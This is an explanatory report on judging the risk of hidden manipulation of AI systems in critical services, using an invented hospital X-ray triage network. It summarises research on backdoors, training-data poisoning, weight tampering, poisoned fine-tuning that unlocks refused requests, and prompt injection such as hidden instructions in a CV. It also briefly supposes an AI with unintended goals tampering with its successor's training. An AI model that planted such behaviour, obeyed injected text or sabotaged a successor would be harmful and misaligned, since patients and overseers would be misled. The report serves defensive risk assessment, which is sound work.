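# Hidden manipulation of AI in critical services: how to judge the risk

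## What hidden manipulation is and why it matters in critical services

Hidden manipulation of an AI system is a deliberate change to its behaviour that users do not know about and would not notice in ordinary use. The system keeps running, and most of its answers stay right. It gives wrong answers only in the cases the manipulator chose, and these look like any other answer.

The worry is about critical domains, which are fields such as health care, energy, finance, transport or defence where a wrong decision can kill people or disrupt essential services. The control room of a power grid belongs to a critical domain, but a music app doesn't. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, warns that the consequences of such attacks grow worse as AI moves into higher-stakes fields.

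A fictional hospital network, with invented figures, serves as an example. It takes 500,000 chest X-rays a year, or about 1,370 a day. An AI system sorts them by urgency as they arrive, and radiologists read them in that order. One in a hundred is urgent, showing for example a collapsed lung that somebody should see within the hour. That makes 5,000 urgent X-rays a year, or about 14 a day. Researchers have carried out this type of attack on real chest X-rays in the laboratory.

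### The terms

The core of the system is a model, a mathematical object that turns an input into an output, here a film into an urgency score. Nobody wrote the rules it follows; they come from training, which sets the model's weights. These weights are numbers for how strongly the model's parts connect, and they make up most of it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights on examples so that the model learns to recognise patterns. The hospital's supplier, for instance, would have trained its model on many old films, each with a radiologist's verdict attached. The AI system also includes the software that feeds films in and displays the queue, and someone could tamper with that too.

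Reliance is how far a service acts on the system's output without an independent check or a working substitute. It is low if a radiologist glances at every film on arrival and treats the AI's ranking as a second opinion, and high if nobody looks at a film until its turn in that ranking.

A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that stays dormant until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees the trigger, a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. A trigger can be very small, and the standard example in image recognition is a square of white pixels. Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the backdoor would keep going off by chance and users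 would become suspicious.

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives a military example in which a security centre is short of good labelled data, so it trains its intrusion detector on open data. In that data, traffic carrying a trigger may be labelled "benign", and the detector would then learn to let such traffic through.

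Poisoning is a method and a backdoor is one possible result, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, distinguishes them by location: poisoning corrupts what the model learns from, while a backdoor is lasting behaviour in the weights. Someone can poison a model merely to make it perform worse, with no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it is relatively easy to catch, because performance drops. Someone with direct access to the weights can also insert a backdoor without touching the data.

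Prompt injection works differently. Someone hides instructions in material that a language model (a model that reads and writes text) takes in, and the model follows them. A job applicant might put "rate this candidate highly" into a CV in white letters on a white page, so that the recruiter can't see the words but the recruiter's AI system can read them. This works because the developer's instructions and the untrusted material reach the model as one stretch of text. The attack doesn't change the model itself, and the effect usually ends once the CV is gone. It still counts as hidden manipulation, since the system behaves differently and its user doesn't know why. An X-ray sorter that takes in only images would be safe from this attack, but a language model that summarises patients' records for the same radiologists would not.

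### Four histories of one wrong answer

Suppose a radiologist finds an urgent X-ray at the bottom of the queue. It could have ended up there in several ways, which look much the same to the radiologist.

When a model scores a medical image too low, the cause may be accidental, such as a blur because the patient moved. Every model makes some errors of this kind, and a hospital that has measured how often they occur can plan for them. But deliberate manipulation can produce the same wrong score. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Mastercard attributing one class of errors in generative AI to either flawed logic or deliberate poisoning of the data.

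Or the supplier may have said in advance, perhaps in the manual, that the system does not assess films of small children and puts them at the end of the queue. For a sick child whom nobody moves up the queue, this is as bad as any error, but the hospital had the chance to plan for it, argue with the supplier or buy something else. An open restriction differs from hidden manipulation because the user knows about it. If the supplier added the same rule in an update without telling the hospital, it would be hidden manipulation, even if the supplier's management had fully approved it. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change that is authorized inside the company can still violate integrity if it is kept secret from the hospital.

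The third possibility is that somebody arranged it. An outsider may have planted doctored films in a public collection that the supplier later used, an employee may have altered the training data, or the supplier may have done it as a matter of policy. The effect on the patient is the same in each case, but the supplier's own tests offer little protection if the supplier is responsible. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives for a related reason, since they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as business. In all these cases, unlike in an accident, somebody chose where the errors fall. A hospital can learn a good deal about next year's accidents from a past error rate, but almost nothing about which patients a manipulator would pick.

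Finally, the cause may be undesirable behaviour that nobody planted. Undesirable behaviour is conduct the operator would reject if they saw it, and it can arise by accident in training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes models that pick up false shortcuts from their data, such as always linking cows with grass. In the same way, an X-ray model could learn to treat films from portable machines as urgent, because emergency wards use those machines, and then rank an urgent film from an ordinary machine too low. Unlike an error caused by a blurred film, this error is systematic and will recur for the same kind of patient.

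These categories overlap. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it exactly as if it were a planted trigger, without having touched the model, and Reese and colleagues say their finding blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sorts AI risks by who or what is responsible. It uses "misuse" for harm that people intend and "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals nobody meant them to have, though Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many of more than 1,600 documented risks fit no single category. Banerjee and Aarne's list of attackers includes a mixed case, an AI system with unintended goals that tampers with the training of its successor, which would be deliberate in some sense but have no human behind it.

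Hidden manipulation is still worth separating from accidents, false shortcuts and open restrictions because the remedies differ. More and better training films reduce accidents and may correct a false shortcut. Reading the contract carefully deals with an open restriction. Neither remedy does much against someone who is trying to avoid detection.

### The argument in four premises

The case for taking hidden manipulation seriously in a critical service rests on these claims:

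1. The service acts on the system's output.
2. Someone can make that output wrong in cases of their choosing.
3. Ordinary use and ordinary tests may not show it.
4. Damage accumulates until someone notices.

If all of them hold, a service can harm people for some time through a system that everyone involved believes is sound. None of them is true by definition, so each needs a different kind of evidence.

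Whether a service acts on the output depends on the service, so you can't tell from the software's brochure. One hospital can use the software's ranking to decide who waits, while staff at another hospital with the same software ignore it.

Researchers have used chest X-rays to test whether someone can make a model's output wrong in chosen cases and whether ordinary tests can miss it. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, used a public collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. They stamped a small block of black pixels on 40% of the training films. On those films they labelled one chosen disease as present and every other disease as absent, so the method can hide a real illness as well as invent one. They then trained a standard image model on the altered and unaltered films together, four times from different random starting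 points.

When the stamp was a block of three by three pixels, the tampered model reported the chosen disease with at least 90% confidence in 99.8% of the stamped films that did not show it. A model trained on clean data did so in 27%, though this figure varied widely between runs. Nwadike and colleagues also measured how well each model told diseased from healthy on films without a stamp, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tampered model scored 0.851 and the clean one 0.846, so a hospital that compared them on ordinary films would have had no reason to reject the tampered one and might have bought it. Mixing one stamped film in a thousand into the test set left the score at about 0.85.

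The experiment convincingly shows that a model can score well on tests and still contain a working backdoor, but it has limits. An attacker would need a great deal of access to alter two in five training films. The figures come from the best stage of each training run, which makes the attack look more effective. The experiment was also done in a laboratory, and doesn't show that anyone has attacked a hospital this way.

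The invented hospital network shows a second way a test can mislead, this time without any trickery. Since 99% of the films are not urgent, a model that called every film "not urgent" would be right 99% of the time. A manipulation that caused one urgent film in ten to be marked as not urgent would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and anyone who watches only overall accuracy would not notice. Tests that measure accuracy on urgent films separately do better, which is why the claim is only that a test "may not show it". How much manipulation better tests can detect is also an empirical question, and the answer changes as methods improve.

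If a system harms some patients every week, the total harm grows until someone stops it. The empirical questions are how fast it grows, how long discovery takes, and how much can be repaired afterwards. In a hypothetical 2028 scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, spies poison an AI system that writes software, and the company takes nine months to find out. By then the attackers have used the planted flaws against banks and military systems. Every program updated in those nine months is also suspect because no one can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, which makes the clean-up a large part of the damage.

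This claim suits services that make many similar decisions every day, such as sorting X-rays or screening payments. It applies less well to a drone that fails when it is needed most, because the harm is immediate and finding the cause a week later is of little use.

The four claims apply just as well to a bribed radiologist, or to ordinary software with a malicious line in it, and hospitals take precautions against both. A trained model is harder to guard for two reasons. A reviewer or a security tool can inspect the written instructions in ordinary software, but, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, poisoned data leaves no such line and ends up in the model's learned behaviour. The same model also sorts all 500,000 films, whereas a bribed radiologist can misread only the ones they are given.

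The argument also does not show how likely manipulation is, because all four claims could be true of a hospital that nobody ever attacks.

### Why the risk rises with reliance

The likelihood can stay exactly where it is and the risk can still grow. To see why, write the expected harm from manipulations that begin in a given year as a product:

expected harm = p × w × a × T × h

Here p is the yearly chance that someone manipulates the system, w is the number of outputs a day that the manipulation makes wrong, and a is the share of those wrong outputs that the service acts on without an independent check. T is the time to detection, measured in days from when the wrong behaviour starts to when someone able to stop it discovers it, and h is the average harm of acting on one wrong output. Greater reliance on the system raises a. If the hospital goes from acting unchecked on a tenth of the system's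 rankings to acting unchecked on nine tenths, and nothing else changes, the expected harm is nine times as large.

In practice, T tends to rise with a, because the people who check outputs independently are also the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Suppose staff check a random share c of the outputs, and the first wrong output they check exposes the whole manipulation. Then the service acts on (1 − c)/c wrong outputs, on average, before discovery. That is one wrong output if staff check half of all outputs, nine if they check one in ten, and 99 if they check one in a hundred. Moving from half to a hundredth roughly doubles the share of outputs on which the service acts blindly, but multiplies the damage by 99. Real checks will do worse, because a radiologist who finds a single urgent film in the wrong place will probably put it down to an ordinary error.

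Banerjee and Aarne write that AI failures become "exponentially more costly" as government offices build the systems deeper into their work. They give no figures, and they probably use "exponentially" loosely. But they are right that the cost rises, and the calculation above suggests that harm can grow much faster than reliance. They also expect attackers to take more interest in a system as more depends on it, which would raise p as well. The argument holds even if p stays constant, and it gives a hospital something to work on, since the hospital has more control over its own checks than over whether anyone wants to attack it.

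The assessment therefore begins with how much depends on the system. It then covers where someone could alter the system's behaviour, what tests can show, how much harm an unnoticed manipulation would do and how likely one is at present. The result must be compared with the risks and benefits that the same system brings today. The dispute over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, is a real case for trying out this assessment.

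## Measuring how much depends on the system

A system can matter a great deal for one decision and very little for another, so a single figure for how much depends on it would mislead. In the invented hospital network, the X-ray sorter's ranking may determine which patient waits but hardly affect what the radiologist writes about the film. An assessment therefore starts by listing every decision the output influences, including those nobody considered when buying the system.

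For each decision, the assessor notes how the system's output takes effect. Advice takes effect only if a person acts on it, a default takes effect unless a person steps in, and an automatic action takes effect before anyone can step in. Advice and defaults can look identical on a screen, but if staff ignore both on a busy day, only the defaults take effect.

The assessor also records whether someone can reverse a wrong decision, and until when. A deadline is more useful here than a yes or no. Moving a misplaced film up the queue takes one click, but that doesn't help a patient whose collapsed lung went unseen all afternoon. The remaining entries are who checks the output, what that person looks at, and how the service would run without the system. For the X-ray sorter the list might look like this:

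| Decision | How the output takes effect | Can staff undo it? | Who checks it | Without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which film a radiologist reads next | Default | Until the patient gets worse | Nobody, until the film's turn comes | Radiologists read films in order of arrival |
| Whether to page a doctor at night | Automatic action | A needless page, yes; a missing one, only if someone notices | Nobody | Ward nurses phone the doctor |
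| What the radiologist's report says | Advice | Until treatment starts | The radiologist, who sees the score first | No change |
| How many radiologists work next month | Advice | The month after | A manager, using the sorter's own count of urgent films | The manager uses older figures |

A manipulation can also affect the staffing decision, which is easy to forget because it involves no patient. If it marks one urgent film in ten as not urgent, the yearly count of urgent films drops from 5,000 to 4,500, and the manager may conclude that the network needs fewer radiologists. Having fewer radiologists would also weaken the fallback for the queue, since reading films in order of arrival takes enough people to keep the queue short. With a four-hour backlog, every urgent film would wait four hours instead of being seen within one. The service could still run without the sorter, but answering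 only "yes" to whether it can would leave out this delay.

### The levels of industrial control

Such a list can follow a scheme that industrial plants already have. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, use it in their guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and dams). They wrote the guidance with other US agencies and authorities from five more countries.

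The Purdue Model sorts a plant's computers into levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and the devices that move things, and their readings can serve as training data. Level 1 holds local controllers, some of which run small models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Level 2 software supervises a single process or production line, and a model there may alert operators to early signs of a fault. Level 3 covers the whole site, where models predict which machines need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies typically use language models, often on data copied out of the plant.

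An assessor can use the level to make a first guess at how an output takes effect. A controller at level 1 acts automatically, often faster than a person could follow. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". A maintenance forecast at level 3 is usually advice, but it becomes a default if planning software turns each forecast into a work order unless someone objects. The assessor therefore still has to check what happens to the output.

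The agencies work through a fictional case in which a model should predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The one risk they name is that the company could replace equipment too early. That would waste money, but someone could inspect the old part and question why it looked fine. Failing to warn of a real failure is more dangerous, and is probably the error a manipulator would prefer. Without a warning, engineers would have no reason to inspect the generator. An inventory should record both kinds of error because they need different checks.

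An operator can also acquire AI as part of other equipment. The agencies report that suppliers increasingly build models into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. They tell operators to list all AI components and any other components that rely on them. The dependent components are easier to overlook because they may not contain any AI themselves. A pump controller, for example, may take its settings from a model's forecast.

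They warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and language models sometimes produce plausible but false answers. These reasons concern accidents, but the risk of prompt injection, for instance through maintenance notes, strengthens the argument.

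The agencies offer these warnings as expert judgement and do not measure how much less operators check or how much skill they lose. Doctors and psychologists have measured some of these effects.

### What happens to the people who check

While a system is running, staff may follow its output instead of their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias, and so be less likely to catch its errors. Once they are used to the system, they may also lose skill and do worse when it is off, which makes them a weaker fallback. A service can have either problem without the other.

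One recent experiment on automation bias closely resembles a hidden manipulation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on such models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Half the doctors were given the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

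Reviewers who didn't know which recommendations each doctor had seen then scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who saw unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. That is a large effect, given that the doctors had just learned to distrust the tool and were free to ignore it.

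The trial probably understates the danger in one way, because a manipulator would alter far fewer than half the cases, and doctors who have watched a system be right for months may be less alert than the doctors in the trial. But it may overstate the danger in another way, because a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague.

Other groups resist bad advice better. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than correct ones. Its discussion contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists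 classifying images from their own field, which may explain the difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that a figure from another group's experiment applies to its own staff.

Incentives and accuracy ratings can also help people catch faulty AI advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments with logic puzzles in which people rejected only 20% of faulty AI advice, but 42% when they had an incentive. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 doctors worked on cases with planted errors. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three language models of different families, which matters for hidden manipulation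 because a rating from the manipulated model itself would be worthless.

The best-known evidence for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics then had the system on for some days and off for others, as part of a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

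Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training doesn't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less motivated and focused without them.

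The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of clinics that never received the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up room for other patients, and the clinics' total rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups.

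Two of the study's less prominent results also call for caution. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain this, but so could different patients or a heavier workload. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination stayed the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

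A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, this share went from 28.3% before they had AI to 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, it went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although some of the inexperienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

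Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with the AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose system suddenly fails, because its staff will have used the AI the day before. The evidence is stronger for automation bias than for lost skill, but a hospital that counts on its fallback should still test how well staff do without the system.

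### The approver who approves everything

The most common mistake in such an inventory is to write "a person approves every output" in the column for checks and treat the matter as settled. This amounts to setting a, the unchecked share in the formula for expected harm, to zero when its true value may be close to one.

The approval rate alone doesn't show which it is. Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 of the sorter's rankings, of which 20 are wrong. One looks at the films and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong rankings and no others. The other clicks through the list and rejects 15 rankings more or less at random, catching an average of 0.3 errors. Both approve 98.5% of the rankings, so both look like conscientious reviewers who sometimes disagree with the sorter.

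The careful radiologist stops 75% of the wrong rankings, while her colleague stops 1.5%. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to know which rankings were wrong, so it can slip in some wrong rankings of its own and count how many each person catches, much as the researchers did in the trial in Pakistan.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that a human check is ineffective, before anyone runs a test. A person who must approve all 1,370 of the network's daily rankings in an eight-hour shift has 21 seconds for each, even with no breaks. That might be enough time to glance at each film, but not to form a second opinion on it.

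Watching how busy people are with the system doesn't help much either. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to check less on unimportant tasks, which is reasonable. Others had begun checking less without noticing, and one said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Hidden manipulation is unlikely to give people such a noticeable warning. The study found no single behaviour that reliably separated good oversight from bad.

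Approval can also become less strict with practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on users of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Newcomers let the tool run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. For programmers this may be good judgement, because they learn what the tool does well and the product keeps improving. But a check that worked in the first month of use may be much weaker a year later, so the inventory needs a date.

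A check is independent only if the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the system, time to examine it, and a record of catching errors. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same score may achieve little. If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong rankings for unrelated reasons, a quarter get past both, but if they miss the same ones because they both relied on a misleading score, half still get through.

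### When many services share one model

The same reasoning applies to whole hospitals. Suppose 40 hospital networks each use a different model from a different supplier, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised. The chance that all 40 escape is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 33%. Now suppose all 40 networks share one model, which also has a 1% chance per year of being compromised.

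| In one year | 40 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised networks | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 1% |
| Chance of four or more | 0.07% | 1% |
| Chance of all 40 | Practically zero | 1% |

The average number of compromised networks per year is the same whether the networks share a model or use separate ones, but a shared model makes years with many compromises much more likely. It produces a year with 40 compromised networks once in a hundred years, whereas separate models produce a year with four or more only about once in 1,500 years. Someone who judges by experience would still think the shared model safer, because 99 years in 100 pass without trouble, while separate models lead to a compromise somewhere in about one year in three.

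The worst case affects even the average harm, because hospitals help each other. If one network has to switch off its sorter, its neighbours can take in emergency patients and lend radiologists. If all 40 have to do so in the same week, no network can spare that help. Suppose a failure does one unit of harm when it happens alone and three units when every network fails together. The average yearly harm is then about 0.4 units with separate models and 1.2 with a shared one, although the average number of failures is the same.

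Attackers who compromised the shared model could affect 200,000 urgent films a year, rather than the 5,000 they could affect through one network's own model. They would put more effort into that, so the 1% yearly chance of compromise may be too low for a shared model. But a supplier with 40 customers can afford better security than any one of them could alone. If it cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, the average number of compromised networks would halve, though the worst case would stay just as bad. A hospital therefore can't judge the risk by looking only at itself, although this arithmetic doesn't prove that 40 suppliers are better than one.

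On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so flights stopped and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days in many places because technicians had to fix machines one at a time.

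The cause was a mistake rather than an attack, and no AI model made the decision. Still, the case shows how far one supplier's error can spread in little more than an hour, and that market share is a poor guide to how much depends on a product. At least everybody noticed the failure. When a computer crashes and shows a blue screen, staff know at once that they need to fall back on something else, but they get no such signal from a manipulated model that keeps running.

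Financial authorities worry about the same kind of dependence. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that reliance on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole system if one suffered a disruption, especially where firms could not switch quickly. That October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. Monitoring is difficult partly because two banks may buy products with different names that run on the same model. An inventory therefore needs to record the model and who hosts it as well as the brand.

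The Bank of England committee also raised a possibility closer to hidden manipulation, in which the models keep running but produce errors. If many banks use models with a common weakness, they may all misjudge the same risks and misprice the same loans. A bank that compared its results with its competitors' would then miss the error, because their results would agree.

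## Finding where the system's behaviour could be altered

Once the hospital network knows which decisions depend on the X-ray sorter, it can work out who could change how the sorter behaves. Many people could, and most of them work outside the network. Suppose the supplier downloaded a general image model, trained it on a public collection of X-rays and on films from two partner hospitals, and then adapted it to the network's machines. The supplier sends an update every three months. The network's IT staff control a settings file, and the sorter reads every new film.

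Each step in the system's life gives somebody access. The assessor needs to know who that is, what they could change, how long the change would last and what trace it would leave. Security agencies usually sort these risks by component. For example, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's cyber-security centre issued jointly with agencies abroad, covers data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services. Going through the steps in order instead lets the assessor see whether a later step would undo an earlier change.

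### Training data

Strangers may be able to tamper with training data. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Image collections can also be exposed. Reese and colleagues describe large datasets whose files are hosted on many web domains. When one of those domains expires, a stranger can buy it and serve altered files to every developer who still downloads from there.

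What a model learns from altered data stays in its weights until later training weakens it or the supplier replaces the model. The evidence of the alteration is in the training data, so investigators can examine it only if the developer kept an exact copy. Even then, they would have to find a few hundred bad documents among millions.

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training text. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is a huge amount to write and publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters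 (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked in models of every size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents made up about one part in 29,000 of the text in the smallest model's standard training set, and about one part in 620,000 in the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text therefore did not protect the largest model.

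The planted behaviour was only gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. A doctor would ignore gibberish from a computer, but a plausible wrong dose is dangerous. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant faulty code or get round a model's safety rules.

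The 72 models also did not go through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, so the study doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive it. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The effect slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

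Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any data into the training set. An attacker who could get one web page in could simply make it longer. That is a fair point, so an assessor should worry less about the number 250 than about who can add documents at all.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack closer to what a hospital should fear. They put false medical information into a popular collection of training text (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told the hospital that language models rely heavily on unverified data.

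The false information made up 0.001% of the training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while the model's results on standard language benchmarks did not change. These benchmarks measure how well a model handles language in general, and a model that has learned a false claim about a vaccine can still read and write as well as before.

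The 4.8% increase is modest, and the researchers measured it with adversarial prompts, which are questions meant to produce bad answers. Ordinary questions from doctors might produce fewer bad answers. The researchers also put the text into the collection themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could have done it. They built a filter that compared the model's answers with a database of medical knowledge. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, though roughly one in five of its alarms was false.

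The figures of 250 documents and 0.001% aren't usable estimates for the X-ray sorter because it is an image model. Nwadike and colleagues altered two in five training films in their chest X-ray experiment, though a smaller share might have been enough. An outsider may be able to contribute to the public collection, but can't get a film into a partner hospital's archive just by publishing it. The people who label films at that hospital already have access to them.

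### Downloaded models

Whoever publishes a model has had full control over its weights, and could have altered them directly instead of poisoning its training data. Such a change can be very selective. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights was enough to plant incorrect biomedical facts. The researchers tested this with 1,025 such facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

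People other than the publisher can also gain access. Reese and colleagues report that the security company Wiz found weaknesses in two platforms that host AI models, Hugging Face and a service run by SAP, and got into customers' private material on both. Other researchers showed that someone could offer a tampered model under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. A downloaded file can also contain ordinary malicious code. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) treat this as a separate attack because it takes over the computer rather than the model's answers.

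Many publishers provide a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed since publication. But a fingerprint does not reveal what the publisher put in beforehand. The supplier should keep the original file, because it is the evidence investigators will need to examine if someone later discovers a problem.

A tampered starting model could affect everything that suppliers build on it. Whether the tampering survives depends on how much the suppliers retrain the model. The hospital network probably doesn't know how much retraining its supplier did, and it may not even know that the sorter began as someone else's model.

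### Later adaptation

Adapting a finished model to a particular job usually means fine-tuning it, which is a shorter round of training on selected examples. Far fewer people have access to these examples than to the open web. Those who do include the supplier's engineers, the contractors who write or label examples, and any hospital staff who choose the films. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

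They also included poisoned examples when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to make it refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the service OpenAI offers its customers.

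This backdoor was harmful because it made the model answer requests that it would otherwise have refused, so the caveat about gibberish doesn't apply. The poisoned Llama model performed about as well on general ability tests as one fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning also comes late in a model's development, so there may be little further training to weaken a backdoor planted then.

On the other hand, the trace is easier to examine, because a person can read a few thousand examples, or at least a good sample of them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a study from October 2025, found that poisoned fine-tuning hardly changed results on medical benchmarks but noticeably shifted the model's weights. An investigator needs access to the weights to look for such a shift, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet doesn't have it. Legitimate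 fine-tuning also shifts the weights, so a shift would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove tampering.

### Updates

A system that works well today may need updating later. ASD's ACSC (2025), in joint guidance on AI data, lists data drift as a major risk alongside poisoned data and the data supply chain. Drift means that the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for instance when a hospital buys new X-ray machines. Refusing every update would protect the network from tampered updates, but its sorter would get worse as the data drifted.

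Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that a typical system keeps learning, either continuously or at intervals, from data it collects in operation. This gives people outside the supplier some influence over the next version. Suppose the supplier of the sorter retrains it every quarter on the network's latest 125,000 films, with the radiologists' reports as labels. If a manipulated sorter gives some urgent films low scores, and radiologists who see those scores before reading the films agree with them too often, the wrong verdicts become training data. The manipulation could then persist after the original model is replaced.

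An update can also replace the whole model. The supplier's release staff can do this, as can anyone who steals their passwords, and the change may reach every customer on the same day. The hospital's earlier test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. A legitimate update may also remove a backdoor that nobody knew about, and the evidence is then lost unless someone keeps the old version.

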